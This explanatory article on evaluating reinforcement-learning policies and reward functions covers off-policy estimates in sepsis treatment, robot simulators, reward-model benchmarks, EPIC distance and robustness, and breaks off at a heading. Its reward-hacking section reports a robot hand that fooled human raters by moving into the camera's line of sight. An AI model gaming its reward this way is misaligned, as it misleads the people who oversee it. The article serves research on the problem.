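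This approach relies on a different set of assumptions. The recorded state must contain everything needed to predict what happens next, and the fitted function must be flexible enough to represent the true values. The records must also include enough examples of the actions that the new policy prefers. If they don't, the function still returns an estimate, but it is extrapolated from other patients or other treatments.

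Evaluators cannot check this function on held-out records as easily as they can check a classifier. The obvious check is to compare the two sides of the Bellman equation at each held-out step and square the difference. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains that this check fails because it penalises even a correct function for unpredictable events.

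For example, suppose patients are equally likely to improve or worsen, and those who improve survive (+1) while the others die (−1). With no discounting, the correct values are 0 at the start, 1 after improving and −1 after worsening. The squared difference is 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, an average of 0.5. An incorrect value function with values of 0, 0.5 and −0.5 has a squared difference of 0.25 at both steps, so it appears to fit better.

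van der Laan and colleagues instead multiply each one-step difference by the gap between two candidate functions before averaging, so that chance events tend to cancel out. In the example, the correct function then scores 0 and the wrong one 0.125. Their full method also subtracts a penalty, and its guarantees are relative to the best candidate available, so it cannot rescue an evaluator whose candidates are all poor.

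Doubly robust estimation combines fitted values with importance weights. For each episode, it computes

V̂(s₀) + Σ γ^t w_t [ r_t + γ V̂(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

and averages the results. The hats mark fitted values, V̂(s) is the fitted value of state s under the new policy, and w_t is the product of the ratios up to step t. The formula starts with the fitted model's prediction and then corrects it using the errors that the model made on recorded steps.

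Suppose a model predicts that approving applicants with a score of 6 earns an average of 0.03 in the first month, but the true average is −0.02. If the old policy approved half of them, each approval has a weight of 2, and the average correction is 0.5 × 2 × (−0.02 − 0.03) = −0.05. The corrected estimate is 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02, which matches the true average.

According to *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum, 2025), the estimate approaches the true value with enough data if either the weights or the fitted values are accurate. When the effective sample size is tiny, however, the correction depends on a few records and may not offset a poor model's errors.

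### Sepsis treatment as a hard case

Sepsis is organ damage that results from the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they don't agree on the best doses. Researchers have many records to learn from, but doctors make treatment decisions every few hours, and the outcome that matters is whether the patient survives.

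Gottesman and colleagues used records of 19,275 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a research database, to learn treatment policies. They divided each stay into four-hour intervals and the doses into 25 combinations, and gave a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. Some learned policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Few such patients had gone untreated, so the algorithm had little evidence against minimal treatment but many records of patients who received aggressive treatment and died.

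They then compared the learned policy with the doctors' own, random treatment and no treatment. Under weighted per-decision importance sampling, no treatment appeared to be the best policy. That policy matches only the records of patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors, so its high estimate reflected that those patients were less ill to begin with.

The learned policy had a similar shortage of matches. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a non-zero weight, and they stayed for 3.7 intervals, compared with 13 for patients overall. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. These are counts of non-zero weights, so the effective sample size by the formula above could be even lower. The fitted model's estimate for the learned policy was more stable but implausibly high, at about 70, although 50 already corresponded to no deaths.

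The AI Clinician, an influential sepsis policy from 2018, faced a similar criticism after another team found that a zero-drug policy outscored the doctors. Its developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), agreed in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the method evaluates a zero-drug policy on only the healthiest patients. They said this did not explain the AI Clinician's score, because their policy gave more vasopressors than the doctors did. They added that in over two thirds of the model's 750 states, more than 5 per cent of the patients had received the recommended action.

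This rebuts the criticism that the AI Clinician scored well by leaving patients untreated. It is weaker evidence that there were enough matching records. If doctors choose the policy's recommended action 5 per cent of the time, they match it three times in a row in only 1 of 8,000 cases, and the average stay in the data had about 14 steps.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, November 2026) shows that the problem remains. The researchers trained a language model to imitate clinicians' treatment choices. Every four hours, the system draws eight suggestions from this model, and a separate value model picks the one with the best predicted outcome, favoring suggestions on which its two internal estimates roughly agree. The researchers tested the policy on 500 MIMIC-III patients whose records they had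 not used in training. They scored survival as 1 and death as −1, with a small discount for time.

| Policy | Fitted Q estimate | Doubly robust estimate (95% interval) | Effective sample size, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.567 | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 500 |
| New policy | 0.685 | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 1.9 |
| Numerical model imitating clinicians | 0.583 | −0.481 (−0.819 to 0.896) | 2.5 |
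| Random treatment | 0.395 | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | 1.0 |

The doubly robust estimates put the new policy 0.214 above the clinicians, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The policy's effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight at the end of the stays.

Both figures can be correct because the effective sample size describes only the weights, while the doubly robust estimate starts from fitted values for all 500 patients. In the table, the fitted values alone put the new policy 0.118 ahead of the clinicians. The other 0.096 of its lead comes from the weighted correction, which is larger for the new policy.

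The interval is narrow partly because the researchers kept the fitted models fixed while resampling the 500 patients 500 times, so it leaves out any error from fitting those models. Resampling also can't create patients who received the treatments the new policy recommends. If the few patients with large weights happened to have similar outcomes, the estimate would vary little from one resample to the next.

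The other rows of the table better show how wrong the correction can be. The numerical model had learned to copy clinicians, so its true value should be close to theirs, as its fitted Q estimate is. But its doubly robust estimate is more than 1.1 lower. The estimate for random treatment is below −1, which is impossible on this scale. These errors are several times the size of the reported gain.

Pei and colleagues regard agreement between the doubly robust and fitted Q estimates as more informative than either alone. Agreement is some evidence, because the two can fail in different ways, but both use the same fitted values, so an error in those values would affect both. The researchers also limited each step's ratio to between 1/20 and 20, which changed 47 per cent of the ratios. Removing the limit lowered the estimate only slightly, from 0.881 to 0.877.

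They obtained a less conclusive result at a second hospital, with 571 patients. There they mixed each policy with the local clinicians' estimated behaviour, choosing the mixture to keep the effective sample size at 10 per cent or more in validation data. The weights were better supported than in the first result, but the estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, which includes zero. This doesn't refute the first result, since the patients were sicker, the actions covered only vasopressors and the mixture diluted the policy.

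The reported gain of 0.214 therefore depends mainly on the fitted values being accurate for treatments that clinicians seldom gave in similar cases. It also depends on the records containing every important sign of how ill the patients were. Pei and colleagues say that their figures are not estimates of changes in mortality and that the policy would need a prospective study before any clinical use.

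Tang and Wiens propose asking clinicians to estimate what would have happened under a treatment the patient didn't receive, as a step between using old records and running a live trial. Simply adding these estimates to the data can cause bias. Suppose half of all patients have an outcome of 1 and half an outcome of 0, whatever the treatment. If the data contains one patient of each kind, adding an estimate of 1 for the first patient raises the average from 1/2 to 2/3. Their method avoids this by dividing each patient's weight between the real record and the added estimates. It did better than ordinary importance sampling in small constructed problems and a healthcare-inspired simulator, even with imperfect estimates. In a real hospital, its value would depend on how well clinicians can predict the outcomes of treatments they didn't give.

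### Simulated and real success of robot policies

A simulator avoids the shortage of matching records because it can run the new policy as often as needed. The evaluator must then check whether success in the simulator predicts success outside it. Robotics researchers can measure this by testing the same policies in simulation and on real robots. Most of the policies in recent studies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models learn largely from demonstrations instead of rewards, but evaluating them in simulation requires the same check.

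These studies usually report Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 when simulated and real scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Several results from 2026 are high. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated scores for picking up objects and the results of 752 real attempts. Correlations for opening and closing things were positive but less certain, and there were fewer real attempts at those tasks. *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs a real scene in simulation, reports 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks. It compared only three policies, and simulated scores unrelated to real performance would still rank three policies correctly one time in six.

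Simulators differ considerably in how well their results correlate with real ones, even for the same policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using five policies, nine tabletop tasks and 1,115 real attempts. The average correlations were 0.785 for REALM, 0.725 for VLA-Arena and 0.402 for SIMPLER. Correlations also varied widely between test conditions. VLA-Arena's was 0.99 when the researchers reworded the instructions but only 0.24 when they changed the lighting or image quality.

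Training the policies briefly on data from REALM before testing them there raised REALM's average from 0.785 to 0.878. A policy that has not been trained on a simulator's graphics may fail because of them, even if it would succeed with a real camera. According to the study, too much of this training has the opposite effect, because the policy memorises fixed movements and its weaknesses under new conditions no longer show.

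*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (November 2026) also tested SIMPLER, comparing its ranking of five trained policies with published real-world rankings. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share reversed, was 0.60. The simulator therefore reversed two of the ten pairs, and an engineer who used it to choose between the policies in either of those pairs would have picked the worse one.

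Simulated success rates can also be inaccurate even when they correlate highly with real ones. If three policies succeed 80, 60 and 40 per cent of the time in simulation but 40, 30 and 20 per cent of the time in reality, the correlation is exactly 1. In *DREAM*, the simulator ranked the policies correctly but underestimated most of their success rates by 7 to 14 percentage points. A correct ranking is enough for choosing a policy, but a factory that needs 95 per cent reliability also has to know the policy's actual success rate.

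A policy can also succeed in different ways in simulation and in reality. In *X2Real* (2026), a robot put a spoon in a bowl in every real trial and in 80 per cent of simulated ones. The real robot did it smoothly at the first attempt, but the simulated one often needed several. The simulated robot did badly on tasks that required precision, where a failed attempt is harder to recover from. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.96 for general tasks and 0.84 with the precision tasks included.

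A success rate also doesn't show whether a robot worked safely. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested household robot policies and recorded whether they finished a task and whether they spilled, tipped or hit something on the way. In the simulator, between 6 and 21 per cent of successful attempts broke a safety rule. Results from a real robot, in scenes that only approximately matched the simulated ones, partly agreed with the simulator results. The paper concludes that simulation gives useful but imperfect indications of real safety problems.

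### Silent defects in a simulator

The robot studies compare simulators that work as their designers intended, but a simulator can also contain programming errors that leave its results looking plausible. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) found five defects in their own benchmark, which simulates traffic in the Moroccan cities of Rabat and Tangier and compares five agents that assign electric vehicles to charging stations. None of the defects stopped the program or produced an obviously invalid number.

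The largest measured error was in the count of rejected vehicles. The program was supposed to add one rejection when a vehicle failed to get a charging place, but it added another every second while the vehicle waited. In one set of runs in Rabat, it counted an average of 9,402 rejections per episode, although only 75 vehicles had set out, so the count was at least 125 times too high. The error also affected learning, because the agent received a penalty for each rejection counted.

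Another defect nearly eliminated the penalty for sending drivers on long detours. For the two agents with neural networks, the program scaled the distance at the end of a trip to between 0 and 1, then divided it by 10,000 as if it were still in metres. The penalty could never exceed 0.0001, while other parts of the reward had weights between 1.5 and 5. A simpler agent received the distance in metres and kept the full penalty, so the benchmark compared agents that had learned from different rewards.

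The benchmark also tested the agents under unequal conditions. Researchers often run two agents with the same seed so that both face the same random events. In this benchmark, however, the agents and the charging stations drew random numbers from a single sequence. An agent that used more numbers for learning changed which ones were left for the stations, so which stations broke down, and when, differed between agents.

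The remaining defects were a reward limit that stayed active even when researchers had switched it off, and four inputs about charging power that the documentation described but the networks never received. The researchers trained networks with and without those inputs and gave them the same 499 situations. The networks preferred different actions in about 16 per cent of cases.

It is less clear whether these errors changed any published conclusion. The researchers repeated an earlier comparison of two reward functions, with and without the shared random numbers, in 56 new runs. The sequence of station breakdowns differed in all 28 matched pairs, but correcting the defect did not detectably change the result. With only seven seeds per condition, they could have missed a moderate effect.

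Moumni and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of eight tests. For example, developers should give the environment and the agent separate random numbers, check the units of every quantity in the reward, and compare the agent's records with the simulator's. When they later rebuilt the benchmark, the checklist revealed two more defects, one of which had kept charging stations full throughout 585 consecutive episode records. The checklist did not cover three other defects. The audit covers a single project, so it does not show how common such errors are elsewhere.

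### Training policies that are easy to evaluate

Researchers usually train a policy first and only then look for a way to evaluate it. Gottesman and colleagues already advised against this in medicine, recommending policies that stay close to what doctors do so that the records can support an estimate. Deshmukh and colleagues build a similar idea into training. Their agent learns to maximise

E[ V(s) − β (V(s) − V̂(s))² ]

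where V(s) is the return the policy really achieves from starting state s, V̂(s) is the return that a separate predictor expects, and β sets how much a wrong prediction costs. An ordinary agent has a β of 0.

Suppose one policy has a true value of 10 and a predicted value of 7, while another has a true value of 9 and a predicted value of 8.5. With β = 0.1, the first scores 10 − 0.1 × (10 − 7)² = 9.1 and the second about 8.98, so the agent prefers the first. With β = 0.2, the scores are 8.2 and 8.95, so the agent prefers the second, giving up one point of return for a policy whose value is easier to predict.

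The researchers proved that this trade-off is general when the predictor is fixed: raising β reduces both the prediction error and the return. Their experiments with a fixed predictor showed the same pattern. They therefore let the predictor keep learning alongside the policy, so the policy doesn't have to do all the adapting.

The predictor takes the policy's returns in short runs from five fixed starting states and predicts the return from any other state. In three simulated movement tasks, the researchers compared the predictor's average error with the errors of standard methods applied to ordinary agents.

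| Training and evaluation method | HalfCheetah | Reacher | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, fitted Q evaluation | 29.5 | 57.3 | 49.6 |
| Ordinary training, per-decision importance sampling | 3.3 | 51.3 | 25.9 |
| Ordinary training, doubly robust | 6.2 | 32.3 | 10.7 |
| Evaluation-aware training, learned predictor | 3.5 | 13.0 | 2.9 |

The new method had much smaller errors in Reacher and Ant, but in HalfCheetah it did no better than per-decision importance sampling. Its returns were close to those of ordinary agents in these tasks and in three small video games. Each result is an average over five seeds, so a small loss of performance could have gone undetected.

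These tests were also easier than the situations that motivate the method, because the short runs followed the same rules as the full task, whereas a test track or a simulator differs from real roads. The method needs the policy's actual returns during training, both to improve the policy and to train the predictor. A hospital could obtain those returns only by treating patients with an unfinished policy, so it would have to train in a simulator, and the predictor would then learn to forecast results in the simulator instead of results with real patients.

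## Judging a reward function by the agent it trains

Off-policy estimates and simulators both measure return, but the reward is only a stand-in for a goal, so an agent can have a high return and still fail at that goal. Gleave and colleagues deliberately built such a case in a maze task where an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They copied the true reward but changed it near one distant spot, so that being there gave more reward than reaching the goal. Agents trained on this altered reward, which the researchers named Mirage, had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for agents trained on the true reward (values closer to zero are better).

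This is reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward through behaviour that does badly on the goal the reward stands for. It also happens when nobody sets out to cause it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using people's ratings of flat images. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight instead of towards the object, because the raters couldn't tell the difference in the images.

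### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a post introducing a paper of the same name, explains this geometrically. It describes each policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state. The return is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, which are limited because an agent can't do everything at once.

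Suppose a tutoring program spends a share x of each lesson explaining and a share y on practice tests, where x + y cannot exceed 1. Pupils' learning is 2x + y, but the program's reward is their test score, x + 2y. The program starts with x and y at 0. The quickest way to raise the test score is to increase x and y in the ratio 1 to 2, which also increases learning. The lesson is full when x is 1/3 and y is 2/3, with learning at 1.33 and the test score at 1.67. After that, the score can rise only if practice replaces explanation. Training ends with nothing but practice, which gives a test score of 2 but learning of only 1, so pupils would have learned more if training had stopped when the lesson became full.

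The post proposes stopping early in this way, using an assumed limit on how far the two rewards diverge, but acknowledges that this can give up a lot of reward. A reader's comment below the post objects that most real cases are different. If a proxy is within ε of the true value everywhere, optimising it loses at most 2ε of that value, so serious failures need a proxy that is badly wrong somewhere. The reader gives the example of a British bounty on dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes. Mirage is also a proxy of this kind, since it matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot. An evaluator therefore has to know whether a reward is right in the situations that a trained agent will seek out, which may be rare in any data collected beforehand.

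### Learning a reward from human comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models often learn the reward from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour, is then fitted to their choices. The usual version assumes that

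P(rater prefers answer 1) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so 102 and 101 would fit equally well. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, which is now the policy, to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

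Developers use a reward model because they don't have the true reward, so they can't check the model's scores against it. The raters' choices are an imperfect substitute. Casper and colleagues cite three projects in which raters agreed with each other or with the researchers 63 to 77 per cent of the time. Comparisons also don't record how strong a preference is. Suppose a rater always values action A at 1, but values action B at 10 in 40 per cent of comparisons and at 0 in the rest, because they don't always recognise its value. The rater prefers A in 60 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model will score A higher, although B is worth 4 on average by the rater's own judgement.

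### The indirect test

Evaluators therefore usually test a reward model indirectly, by training a policy on it and judging what the policy produces. For example, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) judged its reward models partly by using them to train a seven-billion-parameter language model and counting how often that model's answers won on two automated benchmarks. Casper and colleagues have three objections to the indirect test.

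Judging a reward function by the agent it trains is expensive, because each reward model needs its own training run and its own evaluation. For this reason, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared only nine reward models, and still needed 12,190 human votes.

The result also depends on the training procedure, including the algorithm, network, computing time and other settings. It isn't clear which of these choices matter most. In the maze experiments, two of the methods learned a reward and a policy together, and the resulting policies had true returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as training on the true reward. But when Gleave and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on the same two learned rewards, the returns were −27.3 and −30.7. An evaluator would have passed or failed these rewards depending on which policy they tested. A poor result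 can also mean that the reward was fine and the algorithm failed to optimise it.

The last objection is that human approval is used for both training and testing, so the same mistakes can affect both. Raters who watched the trained robot hand through the same camera would approve of it again. More training runs and more votes would not reveal the error, although a second camera might. This seems the most serious of the three objections, because spending more money can reduce the other two.

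Gleave and colleagues add that good behaviour in one environment doesn't show that the reward is right. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, so it passes the test. If A is unavailable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Testing a reward model without training a policy takes less compute. The evaluator collects comparisons that the model has not seen and counts how often the model scores the preferred answer higher. Most reward-model benchmarks report this accuracy, and several groups have measured how well it predicts the quality of a policy.

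A reward model's benchmark score predicts results best when the model is used only to choose among finished answers. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt. On most of the paper's benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked on seven other tests.

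The link is weaker when the reward model trains a policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by reversing a different share of the labels in each one's training data. Each model in turn played the true reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they calculated

[J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π*) − J(π₀)]

where J is the average true reward, π₀ is the original policy, π is the policy trained on the proxy and π* is the policy trained on the true reward. If training on the true reward raises J from 2 to 6 and training on the proxy raises it from 2 to 5, the ratio is 0.75. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n but 0.61 for PPO. For mathematical prompts under PPO, it was only 0.15. Reward models with similar accuracy could also produce quite different policies.

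Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Very low benchmark scores predicted weak policies, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they were built from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the top-ranked reward model.

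Frick and colleagues used human votes to compare language models trained with nine different reward models. Each reward model ranked 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers trained a copy of the same language model on each set of rankings, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public website, then compared the resulting models without knowing which was which. The best scored 1,216, against 1,178 for the original model. Four of the nine scored between 1,172 and 1,176, so training on those reward models' rankings brought no detectable benefit.

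Scores on the Frick team's own benchmark had a correlation of 0.77 with these scores, while scores on the original RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with them. Both correlations are uncertain because they come from only nine reward models, and a 95 per cent interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.77 is probably also too high, because the researchers compared many measures with the same votes and reported the best. They had also deliberately chosen reward models that scored well on RewardBench, which leaves little variation in its scores to predict from.

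In work from 2026, a reward model's accuracy was still an imperfect predictor of the quality of the policy it trains. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. They refined the accuracy measure to ignore some errors that should not affect training. This usually improved its predictions, but the correlation with policy improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its comparisons, which test individual users' preferences, predict policy quality better than other benchmarks do.

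*R-Align* (2026) trained the same language model separately with two reward models that had similar scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only one policy kept improving. The other's average score on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed, which neither the benchmark scores nor the training reward had predicted.

### Why equal accuracy can produce unequal policies

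In another invented example, a language model can answer a question in four ways. It gives the first three answers equally often and almost never gives the fourth, which is gibberish.

| Answer | True reward | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Vague | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Gibberish | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The four answers form six pairs. P misranks only the vague and wrong answers, and Q misranks only the correct and vague ones, so both have an accuracy of 5/6. A policy that fully optimises P always gives the correct answer and has a true reward of 1, while one that fully optimises Q always gives the vague answer and has a true reward of 0.5. Accuracy counts both errors equally, but only an error about the top answer changes which answer the fully optimised policy gives.

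R ranks every pair correctly, but it trains the policy very slowly. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, the push towards an answer at each step is the answer's probability multiplied by its reward minus the average reward. For the correct answer, this is 1/3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.167 under P, but only 1/3 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.0033 under R. P, the less accurate model, therefore starts with a push 50 times as strong. Rescaling R's scores would not fix this, because they already cover the same range as P's. Most of that range separates gibberish, which the policy never writes, from everything else.

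Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They used reward variance, which measures how widely the scores vary across the answers a policy is likely to give. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times as long.

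They also tested this with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They made a version of that reward model that ranked all answers the same way but gave them closer scores. Although this version was 100 per cent accurate, it improved the policy more slowly than learned models that ranked the policy's own answers correctly only 59 to 66 per cent of the time. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, since one of the six models was designed to be accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and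 sometimes fell.

Shang and colleagues showed that some errors in a reward model help training. In their example, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. Suppose the policy starts with a probability of 0.01 for the best answer and 0.3 for the mediocre one. The average reward is then −0.44, and the push towards the mediocre answer is about 26 times as strong as the push towards the best one. The policy settles on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. With different starting probabilities, the same error might make no difference. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model varied with the language model they trained, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer.

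### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Gleave and colleagues proposed the EPIC distance as an alternative to training a policy. It compares two reward functions after removing differences that never change which policy is best. One such difference is scale, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy the same. Another is potential shaping, where a designer assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering, so in the long run the total added reward depends only on where it started.

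EPIC first converts each reward function R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. The shaping terms cancel, so two functions that differ only by shaping have the same standard form. This example has two rooms, γ is 0.9, and every move that ends in the goal room earns 1. The shaped version uses Φ = 1 for the goal room and 0 for the other.

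| Move | Plain reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other room to other room | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Other room to goal | 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Goal to goal | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Goal to other room | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen set of moves. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. In this example it is 0, but it would be 0.24 without the conversion to standard form.

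EPIC can detect differences that the indirect test misses. Two of the reward functions produce the same best route across a small grid if every move succeeds, so agents trained on them would look identical. If the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes it worth taking a detour to avoid a fall that carries a large penalty. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27. In the maze, two learned rewards at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward produced policies with returns of −5.47 and −5.57, close to the −5.19 from the true reward. The two rewards that failed when new agents learned from them were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78.

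Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits how much true return a policy can lose by being optimal for the wrong reward, but the limit is loose. With γ = 0.99, rewards of typical size 1 and the best possible choice of moves to compare, a distance of 0.01 still allows a loss of 16, compared with a total return of 100 for earning 1 at every step.

The choice of moves matters most for reward hacking. With moves from an agent acting at random, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward, closer than any learned reward. With moves from an expert, the distance was almost zero. It rose to 0.397 only when the researchers mixed the two, because the mixed data included moves in the area where Mirage was wrong.

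EPIC's conversion combines states that may never follow one another, so it evaluates a learned reward on situations unlike the reward's training data, where the scores can be inaccurate. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identified this problem and proposed an alternative distance. *STARC* (2023) developed a general family of distances and compared dozens of variants. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses data that contains few of the possible transitions.

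All these distances need a trusted reward function to compare with. Wen, Razin, Shang and their colleagues could measure true reward only because they defined it as the output of another reward model, so their results leave out the errors that human raters make. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a trusted substitute for the true reward. If the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the substitute, the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true reward. But establishing the 0.05 takes some access to the true reward. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing many learned rewards and trusting the largest group that agree, although models trained on the same raters' judgments may agree because they share the same mistakes.

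Even if the true reward were known, the EPIC distance to it would not be a complete test of a reward function. EPIC compares the policies that would be best under each reward, but a real training run stops well before reaching the best policy. Shang and colleagues point out that two rewards can rank all policies identically and still differ in how fast an agent learns from them.

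## What robustness means and how it is measured

A lending policy that earns a good return in its simulator may lose money in a recession, or once applicants learn to inflate their credit scores. Robustness is how well a policy's performance holds up under such shifts from the nominal environment. Researchers roughly agree on this definition, but they measure quite different things and call them all robustness.

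*Review of Metrics to Measure the Stability, Robustness and Resilience* (Pullum, 2023) examined 248 papers from 2002 to 2020 and found little agreement on definitions. Of the 205 quantitative papers, 41 dealt with changes in the operating environment, 20 with altered inputs and 14 with deliberate attacks. Another 35 did not state what their agents were meant to withstand.

### Several properties with one name

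The term "robust reinforcement learning" goes back to Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya, according to Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Morimoto and Doya used it for methods that allow for disturbances and for errors in the model of the environment. Around the same time, Garud Iyengar studied how to choose a policy when the transition probabilities are uncertain. This led to the robust Markov decision process, which replaces the single transition rule P with a set of possible rules and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

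max over π of [ min over P of J(π; P) ]

In the two-month loan example from the first section, the bolder policy lends to an applicant with a score of 6 and, after a repayment, lends again at 7. If p₆ and p₇ are the repayment probabilities at those scores, the policy's value is (p₆ − 0.8) + 0.9 × p₆ × (p₇ − 0.8). With the original probabilities of 0.78 and 0.90, this is 0.050. If the bank thinks each probability could be up to 0.04 lower, the worst case is that both are 0.04 lower, which gives a value of −0.06 + 0.9 × 0.74 × 0.06 = −0.020. The cautious policy rejects the applicant and earns 0 whatever the probabilities are, so its worst case is better.

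The result depends on which combinations the set allows. If the two reductions could add up to no more than 0.04, the bolder policy's worst value would be 0.007, and it would win. The first version, where each state's probabilities can take their worst values regardless of the others, is called rectangular. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains that researchers accept this pessimism because a program can solve the rectangular version state by state. For general sets the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

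A distributionally robust process is usually less pessimistic, because it limits how likely the bad environments are. If the bank believes that both probabilities fall in at most one year in five, the bolder policy's worst average is 0.8 × 0.050 + 0.2 × (−0.020) = 0.036, and it is again the better choice.

Resistance to false observations is a different property. The environment keeps its usual rules, but an adversary alters what the agent sees. An applicant with a true score of 5 might appear to have a 7, leading the agent to approve a loan it would otherwise have refused. In the robust process above, the agent sees the correct score, but the environment's rules change, so the score no longer means what it used to. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, warn against confusing the two, since papers call both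 "robust reinforcement learning".

Other researchers test a policy in randomly varied environments and report the average, E[J(π; P)], where P now comes from a distribution the evaluator chooses. This average can be high even if the policy fails disastrously in rare cases.

Generalisation to unseen tasks goes further, because a new task may call for different behaviour. Xu and colleagues treat it separately from robustness and give the example of a self-driving car that has to cope with new cities, weather and seasons. Evaluators measure it by testing the agent on tasks kept out of training.

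Consistency is how little an agent's results vary when the environment stays the same. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measured variation within a training run, between training runs, and between episodes of one trained policy. It applied these measures to five algorithms on simulated control tasks and to four variants of DQN on 60 Atari games. The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. These tests don't vary conditions such as floor friction, so a policy that is perfectly consistent on them may still collapse when those conditions change.

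### Stability and resilience

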